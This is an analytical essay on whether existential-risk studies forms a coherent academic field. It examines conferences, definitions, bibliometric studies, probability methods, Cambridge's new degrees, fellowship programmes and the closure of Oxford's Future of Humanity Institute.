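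Travel costs also affect who speaks, though perhaps less than expected. The 2020 conference was entirely online, yet none of the fourteen speakers listed worked for an organisation clearly based outside Europe and North America, with the possible exception of Ndidi Nwaneri, who represented an international association for development ethics. Even without travel costs, the organisers' own contacts apparently still determined who spoke. However, the list is only a selection, and the recordings may include other speakers.

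Changes of staff and funding at the centre also affected who spoke. The 2022 programme had so many Cambridge speakers because much of it presented the results of one grant-funded Cambridge project. Historians got their session in 2024, after the historian Matthew Connelly had become the centre's director, and he chaired it with Julia Irwin of Louisiana State University. History could drop out of the programme again under another director.

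CSER's announcements for the 2026 conference listed sessions but no speakers. Everyone with an accepted poster is offered a lightning talk, which makes it easier for newcomers to be heard, but travel costs could still keep many of them away. Someone coming from Africa or South Asia would spend much more on the flight, visa and hotel than on the fee listed on the University of Cambridge booking page.

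## Whether the literature holds together

Scholars can share a field without meeting often if they read one another's work, use their main terms in the same way and agree on what counts as a good result. Researchers on existential risk read a common set of founding works, but they agree much less about definitions and methods.

### Rival definitions

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord tested definitions of existential catastrophe on imaginary dictatorships. The simplest definition counts only the end of humanity and its descendants. They imagined a regime that rules the earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins farming and everyone dies. Under the simplest definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although humanity lost almost everything when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition,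 which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then gave humanity a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers this case. If people do escape, their loss was never permanent, so it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, yet the reasons to prevent it would have been the same. They therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Value means whatever people care about, and expected value weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

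Other definitions are simpler. CSER's website once described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species", according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the technology think tank IEET. For its bibliography, CSER defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause at least about 10 million deaths. A stricter threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, would now mean about 800 million deaths. Existential risk can also mean a threat to the existence of anything at all. Jehn and colleagues cite a paper on climate change that uses the term for threats to the survival and basic needs of a person, a community, a state or all of humanity.

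Suppose a world government seizes power, kills 50 million people and abolishes every other state. It falls after 200 years, and humanity recovers fully. At the time of the takeover, humanity had a 5% chance of ever escaping. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and permanent tyranny would be worth nothing, the takeover cuts the future's expected value to 5% × 100 = 5.

| Definition | Was the tyranny a catastrophe of this kind? |
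|---|---|
| Human extinction | No |
| Permanent, drastic loss of potential (Bostrom) | No in hindsight, though nobody could be sure during the 200 years |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Yes, because 95% was lost at the takeover |
| Extinction or collapse of civilisation (CSER's bibliography) | Probably not, if farms, cities and schools kept working |
| At least 10 million deaths (CSER's line for "catastrophic") | Yes |
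| Death of 10% of humanity | No, since 50 million is about 0.6% of 8 billion |
| Threat to a thing's existence | Yes for the abolished states, no for the species |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord would add that the regime's fall was an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. But their answer depends on the chance of escape. At 90%, the takeover would have reduced expected value by only a tenth, which is not a large fraction, even though people would have suffered the same 200 years of tyranny. They also mean objective probabilities, so a takeover by a regime with a fatal weakness that nobody had noticed might not count as an existential catastrophe.

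In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that two of these definitions, loss of potential (properly understood) and loss of expected value, are theoretically equivalent, though she admits she has no watertight argument. On that reading, Bostrom's definition would also count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, although someone who judges by how events turned out would still disagree.

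Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that the definitions agree in most cases. An asteroid that killed everyone would satisfy all of them. But many of the disasters in this literature would leave survivors, and whether those count depends on the definition. The definition also affects probability estimates, so one author's figure for extinction and another's for the collapse of civilisation can differ without either being wrong.

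The meaning of "existential risk" varies by subject. Jehn and colleagues found that most papers on AI use it to mean extinction, while most on pandemics use it loosely for something very dangerous. Only two of the climate papers they examined addressed what an existential risk from climate change would be. One used temperature thresholds, classing warming above 3°C as catastrophic and above 5°C as beyond catastrophic. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, although it quotes Bostrom's broader definition.

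Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the whole field, because writers almost always use the term in its original sense of a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A shared name would make papers easier to find. It would do less to settle what the field studies, because this definition excludes so little that writers can easily agree on it.

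### TERRA, the centre's bibliography

Because the terms are so loose, a keyword search returns much irrelevant work. CSER tried to address this with The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), an online bibliography that uses volunteers and a neural network to sort the results. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes how TERRA works and reports on its first ten months.

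They began in 2017 by searching Scopus, a database made up mainly of journal articles, for the keywords behind an earlier bibliography, which covered work up to 2013. Whenever the search missed a publication that was in both the earlier bibliography and Scopus, they looked for a keyword that would catch it. The final list includes "existential risk", "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". The search also finds publications whose reference lists contain one of eight narrower phrases.

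Volunteers then read titles and abstracts in random order and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everyone would qualify, but one on the geological traces of an ancient impact would not. Anyone could take part, and the team recruited people on social media and at a workshop during the 2018 Cambridge conference. The team invited those who assessed at least 500 publications to become co-authors of the paper. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications found.

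The team trained the neural network on 80% of the labelled abstracts and tested it on the rest. The network uses the first 200 words of an abstract to calculate the probability that the publication is relevant. Users can choose how cautious the filter is. Recall is the share of relevant publications the filter selects, and precision is the share of its selections that are relevant.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Selected from 2,758 unlabelled publications | Probably relevant |
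|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, a reader would have 1,500 fewer abstracts to read but would miss about one relevant publication in 25. Three-quarters of the remaining publications would still be irrelevant. The network's selections are therefore only suggestions, which go out in a monthly email. A publication enters the bibliography after at least one person has assessed it.

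These figures measure how well the network reproduces human judgements, and the humans often disagreed. At least two people assessed 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 received at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 received two. Average agreement was 87%, largely because so much of the material was plainly irrelevant. For publications with at least one vote for relevance, it fell to 56%, so there was roughly one vote against for every vote in favour.

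The volunteers' disagreement is strong evidence that the literature's boundaries are unclear, because they all had the same written criteria. Requiring a second vote would cut this part of the literature by almost two-thirds. But some of the disagreement may have arisen because not all the volunteers knew the subject well.

Agreement also varied by threat. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and dangers from space. It was no better than average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure, and geological disasters such as supervolcanoes. Scientists first organised around human survival because of nuclear weapons, yet volunteers were less sure about including papers on war in the bibliography than papers on biotechnology. Shackelford and colleagues warn against marginalising the less distinctive threats, but note that their volunteers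 were not a random sample of researchers.

The bibliography also has deliberate gaps. Its creators divided the possible causes of disaster into fifteen categories and concentrated on ten. Totalitarianism is one of the other five, so the tyranny in the example above would fall outside TERRA's main interests whichever definition one chose. Scopus leaves out many books, including Rees's *Our Final Century*.

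Bostrom once complained that scholars had published less on human extinction than on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues reply that the literature is now "voluminous" and growing exponentially. But the curve they fitted to their data is a quadratic, which grows more slowly than an exponential in the long run. They also found that a falling share of the search results was relevant, so readers had to go through more papers to find each useful one.

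It is uncertain whether anyone still updates TERRA regularly. In a note to the 2024 reprint of *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, the anthology's editors wrote that CSER continued to maintain it. On the project's home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, CSER also promises monthly additions, but the concept map there dates from March 2020. The 17 dated digests in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021*, which list 128 publications in all, stop in January 2021. The automatic search may well have continued, but keeping the bibliography current also requires people to check the results.

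### What the reference lists show

Jehn and colleagues at first avoided the problem of human labelling by comparing reference lists. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 and treated two as related if they cited the same works. Rarer shared references counted for more. A work cited by only two documents added 1/2 to the link between them, while a work cited by 100 added 1/100 to each link.

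Software then grouped documents that were strongly linked. The researchers removed weakly connected documents, very small groups, and groups in which "existential risk" had another meaning, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications and duties to future generations |
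| Artificial intelligence | Superintelligence, nearer-term harms and the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, and the dangers of possible remedies |
| Governance | International institutions and solar geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Mostly lessons from Covid-19 |
| Transhumanism | Using technology to make people more moral or longer-lived |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people when dust blocks the sun or infrastructure fails |
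| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread through connected systems |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases and the perception of extreme events |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Synthetic biology and possible misuse |

All ten clusters share some references, though sometimes very few. The foundational works overlap most with the works on AI and climate change, and research on food also draws heavily on them. The remaining clusters share more references with other clusters than with the foundational works.

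Five papers from the 2018 special issue of *Futures* each drew mainly on a different literature and are in different clusters. The paper by Avin's group is in the foundations cluster, Kareiva and Carranza's is under climate change, and Halstead's is under governance. The paper on the Human Brain Project is under reasoning and risk, and the one on preventing supervolcanic eruptions is with the food research.

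The clusters are only approximate. Ord's *The Precipice*, a general book about existential risk, is in the same cluster as the research on food. Jehn and colleagues guess that this is because both are unusually interdisciplinary.

About half of the original documents had too few references in common with the main group to be included. Many were irrelevant, and OpenAlex had missing or faulty reference lists for some. But CSER's textbook, *The Era of Global Risk*, and Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* were also excluded. The researchers had to search the discarded documents by hand to recover such works. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, since most researchers on the subject work within an older literature with its own references.

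Jehn and colleagues deliberately searched only for two phrases that the field itself had made popular, then dropped whatever did not connect to the rest, so their method makes the field look more coherent than it is. Their conclusion that the field is "firmly established" fairly describes its output, which rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but it is weaker as a judgment of the field's coherence. Five of the nine authors also worked at CSER or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, two of the institutions they identify as central to the field.

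A small number of people may account for much of the connection. A few authors wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food clusters, and Seth Baum and David Denkenberger published the most overall. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of publications. Judging by first names, about 75% of all authors and 85% of those in the food cluster were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. A narrow group can develop common references by citing colleagues, so shared references do not show that researchers elsewhere find those works useful.

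No journal covers the whole subject either. *Futures* is prominent only in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning, so a regular reader of either journal would miss most of the field.

### Methods for estimating probabilities

Researchers on every threat want to know how likely a catastrophe is, so one would most expect them to share methods for estimating likelihood. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review first published in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind these claims on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. The table gives their ratings for six approaches.

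| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
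| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |

The ratings are informal, but they show a clear tendency for more rigorous methods to be harder for a small, interdisciplinary group to use. Most of the people who adapted large scientific models came from outside existential-risk studies. Bayesian networks extend fault trees by showing how the probability of each event depends on others, but no one had yet applied them directly to existential risk.

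Simple models are popular because they need little more than a historical record and an assumption. For example, researchers have estimated the risk of a vast bioterror attack by extending the pattern of smaller ones. The result depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as they grow. If attacks become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one that kills a billion people would be 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times rarer than one that kills 10,000. If they become ten times rarer with each increase, it would be 100,000 times rarer. There may be too few past attacks to show which assumption is better.

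Researchers can disagree even when they use the same model. Two estimates of the chance that experiments on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic were based on the same chain of events, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Historical records can also mislead by their silence. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of a century without one is:

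(1 − 0.004)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 67%

A researcher with only 100 years of data would probably see no asteroid strike and underestimate the danger. Counting asteroids that narrowly missed the earth would improve the estimate, and other researchers have used near misses in the same way to study nuclear war.

Researchers had no such record for AI. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion, as did 45% of the sources overall. Some surveyed many experts and others gave one person's view. Earlier authors had suggested ways for an individual to judge more carefully, such as stating how much each piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of survival. Beard and colleagues found no good example of these techniques in the literature on existential risk.

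The choice of method thus depends mainly on the threat, as the contrast between asteroids and AI suggested. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Some concern extinction, others concern collapse, and others do not specify how bad the event would be. Ranking threats by these figures in one table therefore means comparing different events measured in different ways.

The review did start a discussion. In a reply introduced in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum called it excellent and expanded on it. Beard and colleagues then answered him, and a reader quoted the abstract of their answer in a forum discussion of *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. They accepted Baum's point that rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. They also raised concerns about terms such as "existential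 catastrophe", which can be used to describe an event or to judge it. A field needs exchanges like these, although the participants already knew the subject and its institutions well.

### Can a field have many methods?

A young field can reasonably try several approaches before it settles on any. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that people understand catastrophic risk differently, and they think different classifications can complement one another. A researcher may want to know which systems a disaster would damage, while an official may want a simple scale of severity. They also argue that studying one kind of risk need not mean neglecting another, so the field can study both sudden and slow disasters.

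This is a good defence of having several classifications, but a weaker one of having several definitions. Different classifications of the same risks can all be useful, but readers cannot compare two estimates of "existential risk" without knowing what each one counts. Researchers could solve much of this problem without agreeing on a definition, by stating the outcome and the period whenever they give a probability.

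Using different methods is most valuable when they can check one another. Geologists can date a layer of rock from its fossils or from the radioactive decay of its minerals, and if the dates conflict, they know to look for a mistake. In existential-risk studies, people mostly use different methods for different threats, so such checks are much rarer.

Some of the field's claims can be checked, but the checks have had little effect. For example, many existential-risk researchers cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although volcanologists often regard it as too pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. In a more coherent literature, researchers who cite the figure would know about the volcanologists' doubts.

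The work on food, which also gave the Cambridge conferences some continuity, shows that researchers with varied methods can build on one another's results. Most of it goes back to two publications from 2015, one comparing the cost-effectiveness of emergency foods and the other mapping ways to make the food supply more resilient. Later researchers studied protein from microbes, chemically synthesised food and edible leaves, and others modelled how a loss of sunlight would affect world agriculture. Their methods come from chemistry, economics and climate science, but they all ask how many people could eat after a disaster. As in some other clusters, a small group wrote most of the papers, so the work is better evidence of what a focused team can do than of what the whole field has done.

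Methods for collecting expert judgement are the easiest to apply to every threat. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Conservation biologists have improved such methods for their own work. Jehn and colleagues also mention an effort to adapt forecasting techniques to global risks, which led to a forecasting tournament in 2022.

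Researchers could make these methods a common standard, but they would have to test the experts as well as question them. A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when claiming to be 70% sure. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that most people can learn this within a few hours, yet few of those who published personal estimates of catastrophe reported any such training. Experts can practise only on ordinary questions with known answers, and someone who does well on those may still be wrong about human extinction.

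## Degrees, posts and research centres

CSER was founded in 2012, but nobody could take a Cambridge degree in its subject before October 2025. Newcomers usually trained in another discipline and learned the subject by joining a research centre or going to its meetings. A small community can sustain itself this way, but it depends on other disciplines for all its recruits.

In the summer of 2024, the university's General Board approved Global Risk and Resilience as a new subject for the Master of Philosophy (MPhil), a one-year postgraduate degree, according to Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024). The Degree Committee for the Faculty of Philosophy had recommended it.

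### The master's degree

The degree takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time, according to the listing *Global Risk and Resilience* on the careers website Prospects. The University of Cambridge says the two core modules, Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience and Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience, involve 24 hours of teaching in total. Students also take at least four electives of six hours each and do eight hours of practical work on futures methods, which are techniques for thinking systematically about what might happen. Each student gets ten hours of one-to-one supervision.

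| Assessed work | Maximum length | Share of final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation | 12,000 words | 50% |
| Two essays on core or elective modules | 5,000 words each | 40% |
| Essay on futures methods | 2,500 words | 5% |
| Presentation of work in progress | 20 minutes | 5% |

Students may write both essays on electives, so they can earn most of their marks without writing directly about the core modules. The one piece of work on methods counts for 5%. The electives change from year to year with the research interests of the staff. Two graduates of the same year might share only 32 hours of teaching, which is not much common training for people who are supposed to be able to find one another's mistakes.

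The University of Cambridge welcomes applicants to the master's course from any academic background if they have a good upper-second-class degree. Unlike a master's course in physics, which can build on three years of physics, this one has to start from the beginning because its students may not have studied the subject before. Their applications have to show that they can choose a suitable research question and plan how to answer it.

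Demand was good. Physics Today reports that the first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, whose backgrounds included mathematics, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work. These destinations suit a field whose researchers want governments to act on their work. But a discipline also needs some graduates to stay and do research, and one class is too few to show how many will.

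CSER has also changed how it describes the subject. The first core module in an earlier CSER syllabus, *Course Content*, introduced "Existential Risk Studies", an "emerging transdisciplinary field" whose history and sociology students would examine critically. The University of Cambridge now promises an understanding of "the field of global risk studies" and has dropped the history from the learning outcomes. It still wants students to learn about the ethical and methodological difficulties and the pitfalls of irresponsible research.

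The new wording was probably chosen for practical reasons, since an employer in the civil service will understand "global risk" and may be wary of "existential". Still, a degree normally carries the name of its discipline, and Cambridge's degree doesn't use "existential risk studies", the name in its textbook. If a discipline does grow out of this course, its members may well call it global risk and resilience.

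Other universities offer degrees with similar names. University College London has an MSc called Risk, Disaster and Resilience, and Durham University's *Risk masters modules* lists degrees in environmental hazards, climate and security, each with "risk" in the title. CSER nevertheless told Cambridge colleagues in a call for supervisors, C2D3's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, that its market research had found "no similar offering elsewhere". The electives in CSER's degree are certainly an unusual combination, covering nuclear security and AI as well as disaster risk and health protection.

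In 2024 the university advertised "the world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies". This may be true of courses with that name, but Kyoto University's graduate school of human survivability already had a doctoral student working on solar storms in 2018.

### A doctorate from 2027

The University of Cambridge has opened applications for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, and the first students are due to start in October 2027. Until now, students who wanted to continue after the MPhil had to apply to an established faculty for a PhD. The new PhD matters more than the MPhil because most academics learn what counts as good work in their subject during their doctorate.

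According to the University of Cambridge, the PhD will take three to four years of full-time research and end with a thesis of up to 80,000 words. Students will agree their topics with CSER, usually attend its weekly seminars and present their work at its events, such as the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. The conference will therefore have a regular supply of speakers whose main work is on the subject, which it has mostly lacked.

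Doctoral students will not have to take a course in the field's own concepts and methods, though they may sit in on MPhil modules if their supervisor and the teacher agree. A student could come from public health, write a thesis on pandemics and leave without having learned how to assess any other risk.

The university says that its graduates will be able to "extend the forefront of the discipline", but British universities use the same phrase for doctorates in every subject, so its use here means little. The same course description calls global risk and resilience a "rapidly expanding area" and treats public health and AI governance as its "subdisciplines", though many people in public health would not expect to see their field classified that way.

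### Who pays the teachers

CSER has had to hire people to teach all this. The table lists the main posts and how long the funding for each was meant to last.

| Post | Date | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Started July 2023 | Five years |
| Two assistant professors | Advertised 2024 | Four years in the first instance |
| Teaching associate | Advertised February 2025 | Three years |
| Assistant professor in global risk and resilience | Applications closed February 2026 | Three years in the first instance |
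| Research associate on environmental risks | Advertised June 2026 | Fixed term |
| Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk | Recently endowed | Permanent endowment |

The first two assistant professors were to lead the MPhil, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*. The university's later advertisement, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, used the degree's name in the job title. The staff list in CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* already gave Charlotte Hammer that title, followed by "Health Security" in brackets. These academic posts carry something like the field's own name, as none did when the conferences began, but they are all at one centre.

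The advertisements also show where CSER expected to find its teachers. It asked for a PhD "in a relevant field", and for the teaching associate it listed philosophy, law, geography, social psychology and computer science among the suitable subjects (CSER, 2025). For the research associate, it wanted someone with a technical doctorate who was curious about how their specialism connected with extreme risks (University of Cambridge, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2026). CSER didn't yet offer a doctorate in the field, so it could hardly have asked for one. Advertisements from about 2031 will be worth watching, because CSER's own doctoral graduates will then be competing with geographers and lawyers for the same jobs.

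Graduates will have few jobs to compete for. CSER advertised at least five academic posts in the two years to June 2026, which is a lot for one centre. A single class of 30 could fill them all, and a new class graduates every year. Most graduates will have to work outside such centres, and those who want to stay in universities will probably need posts in politics or engineering departments.

The professorship is the strongest sign that the subject may last at Cambridge. Carl Feinberg, who made his money in software, endowed it with a multi-million-dollar gift, which Martin Rees called "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University" in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. Krishnan observed that new disciplines often begin with a chair. An endowment also continues to fund a post even if the donor loses interest.

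The director's post had no such protection. The Future of Life Institute explains in *University of Cambridge*, a note on its $1 million grant, that the money allowed CSER to fund the position for five years and that CSER could not have recruited Matthew Connelly without it. Connelly served for less than two years and had left by March 2025, when the political scientist S. M. Amadae took over.

### Summer fellowships and the move to AI

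Students had meanwhile organised a quicker way into the subject. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), founded in 2021, ran a summer fellowship that paid undergraduates and more experienced researchers to spend ten weeks on a research project. In 2022 CERI had streams for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change, and a fifth for other projects.

CSER's researchers mentored the fellows. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes a pair who studied how companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers, since a malicious buyer might use the DNA to recreate smallpox. Ten weeks on a problem like that is a good way for an undergraduate to test whether research is worth pursuing.

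The fellowship then became a separate organisation, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). ERA expected to have supported more than 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023, and the total has since passed 200, according to its *Alumni outcomes*. In one summer, 31 people came from countries including South Africa, Israel and New Zealand, according to *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, published by Trinity College, Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at the college, had set up the programme. The fellowship has trained several times as many people as the MPhil, though for a much shorter time.

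In 2023 ERA still offered research on climate and nuclear weapons. The next year it concentrated on AI, and for summer 2026 it advertised tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. It had dropped its other subjects except biosecurity, which it covered in a separate fellowship on the overlap with AI. ERA now describes its purpose as reducing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

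ERA gave two main reasons for the change. Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers who could act as mentors, and former fellows who had worked on AI had done especially well. Four of the six alumni it highlighted had worked on AI safety. Both reasons make sense for a programme that wants its fellows to have successful careers, but the second also reflects who was hiring. Fellows who choose AI are more likely to find work, and the programme can then use their success as a reason to offer more places in AI.

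Six stories chosen by the organisers cannot show what most fellows did next. ERA says its alumni work in industry, universities and government. It warned readers of an earlier set of profiles not to treat them as proof of its impact. To judge whether the fellowship had supplied the wider field with researchers, one would need to know how many of the first 60 fellows still worked on any catastrophic risk five years later, and on which risks.

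ERA's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $1.75 million by December 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes one grant of £661,720 as being for students working on "reducing existential risks" in general, so the grant's stated purpose does not explain the move to AI.

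Other early-career programmes still cover a wider range of subjects. The ILINA Program, a fellowship for Africans, includes catastrophic risk and the long-term future among its subjects. Cecil Abungu of ILINA appeared with Shiralkar at *Existential Risk Dialogues*, a public event held by CSER in 2024. The broadest summer programme may now be in Chicago.

### Chicago, Stanford and other centres

The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, at the University of Chicago a few years after CSER was set up. Since 2022, more than 100 students have taken part in its ten-week summer programme, where they have studied nuclear winter, ways to detect pandemics in waste water, and deception by AI agents. XLab also teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?". Holz told Physics Today that the ultimate goal was "to create a new discipline that holistically addresses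 existential threats", and XLab plans to offer a degree eventually.

Holz argues on practical grounds for teaching the threats together, because people who worry about AI usually worry about it in combination with something else, such as nuclear command systems or cyberattacks. His students also dislike being told to study only one threat. Sociology and computer science also needed interested students before universities would pay for departments, though the students' preference doesn't prove that the threats form a single subject.

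Stanford has put more effort into meetings. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* followed a 2023 volume, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*. The initiative held symposia in 2025 and 2026. It has also run courses, undergraduate fellowships and a study of cascading risks, in which one failure sets off another.

The 2026 symposium lasted a day, and in-person registration filled up beforehand. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists 18 speakers, eight of them from Stanford, counting the Hoover Institution on its campus. Most sessions dealt with a single threat, such as AI or biological weapons. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller and the energy researcher Mark Jacobson. Only Stephen Luby, the initiative's co-founder, was listed under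 an existential-risk organisation. The others could all have given similar talks at a conference in their own subject, much like the keynote speakers at Cambridge in 2016.

Luby's research fits the wider field better. He is a public-health physician who is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms. If it made a profit in ordinary times, the equipment would already exist when a catastrophe ruined harvests. Researchers on emergency food have been discussing the same problem at the Cambridge conferences, which shows that people at different centres can contribute to one line of work.

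The Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) held a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk in 2017. UCLA's interest had some connection to Cambridge, as CSER advised on global-risk projects at UCLA, the Australian National University and Warwick, according to doc.surf's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Mimir Center at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm studies the long-term future.

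The centres run their own meetings. A learned society could hold a joint conference for them, with its members electing the organisers and choosing a different university each time. The society could also publish the journal that Jehn and colleagues thought the field might want. A society and a journal would cost far less than a department, and both could continue if Cambridge lost interest.

### The closure of the Oxford institute

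Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the oldest research group of its kind, in April 2024. By the institute's own account, its relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had become increasingly difficult. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

Fame and willing donors were evidently not enough to keep the institute open. Its staff needed a faculty's permission to spend money on hiring, and the faculty had its own subject to look after. The closure clearly illustrated Krishnan's earlier warning that interdisciplinary centres are easier to close than departments.

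The field survived, but the closure left it more dependent on Cambridge. Within six months the university had approved the MPhil, advertised two assistant professorships and sold out a conference. Researchers can take their ideas elsewhere, as Anders Sandberg did in Stockholm, but a group that has argued together for years is harder to rebuild in another city.

Having several centres protects the field less if they rely on the same donors. If five centres each had an independent one-in-five chance of closing in the next decade, the chance of all five closing would be (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or one in 3,125. If all five would close without a particular donor, and that donor had a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing, the chance would be at least one in ten. Real centres are somewhere in between. The Future of Life Institute has supported both CSER and XLab, for example, but each has other income. Even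 one closure matters because so few centres work on several existential risks.

### Doing without a department

Arguably, none of this requires a department. CSER has obtained master's and doctoral programmes and an endowed chair as a centre within the Institute for Technology and Humanity. A department might have done worse, because it would have had to decide which subjects belonged to it, and colleagues elsewhere might have been less willing to help a rival. As a centre, CSER could seek MPhil supervisors from across the university.

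Environmental studies is an encouraging precedent, since universities teach it widely although it never became a full discipline in Krishnan's sense. Existential-risk studies could become similarly established with a few degrees, some joint appointments and a regular conference. Its graduates would work in ministries and insurance companies as well as universities, and its researchers would also keep working in fields such as geology or law. This may reduce risk more than a full discipline would, because officials who understand the subject can act on it.

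The reply is right about departments, but the field still needs secure jobs. The three assistant professorships that CSER advertised between 2024 and 2026 have guaranteed funding only until about 2029. The first doctoral students will start in October 2027 and finish in 2030 at the earliest. Unless the university or a donor renews the money, some of them could lose their supervisors before finishing their theses.
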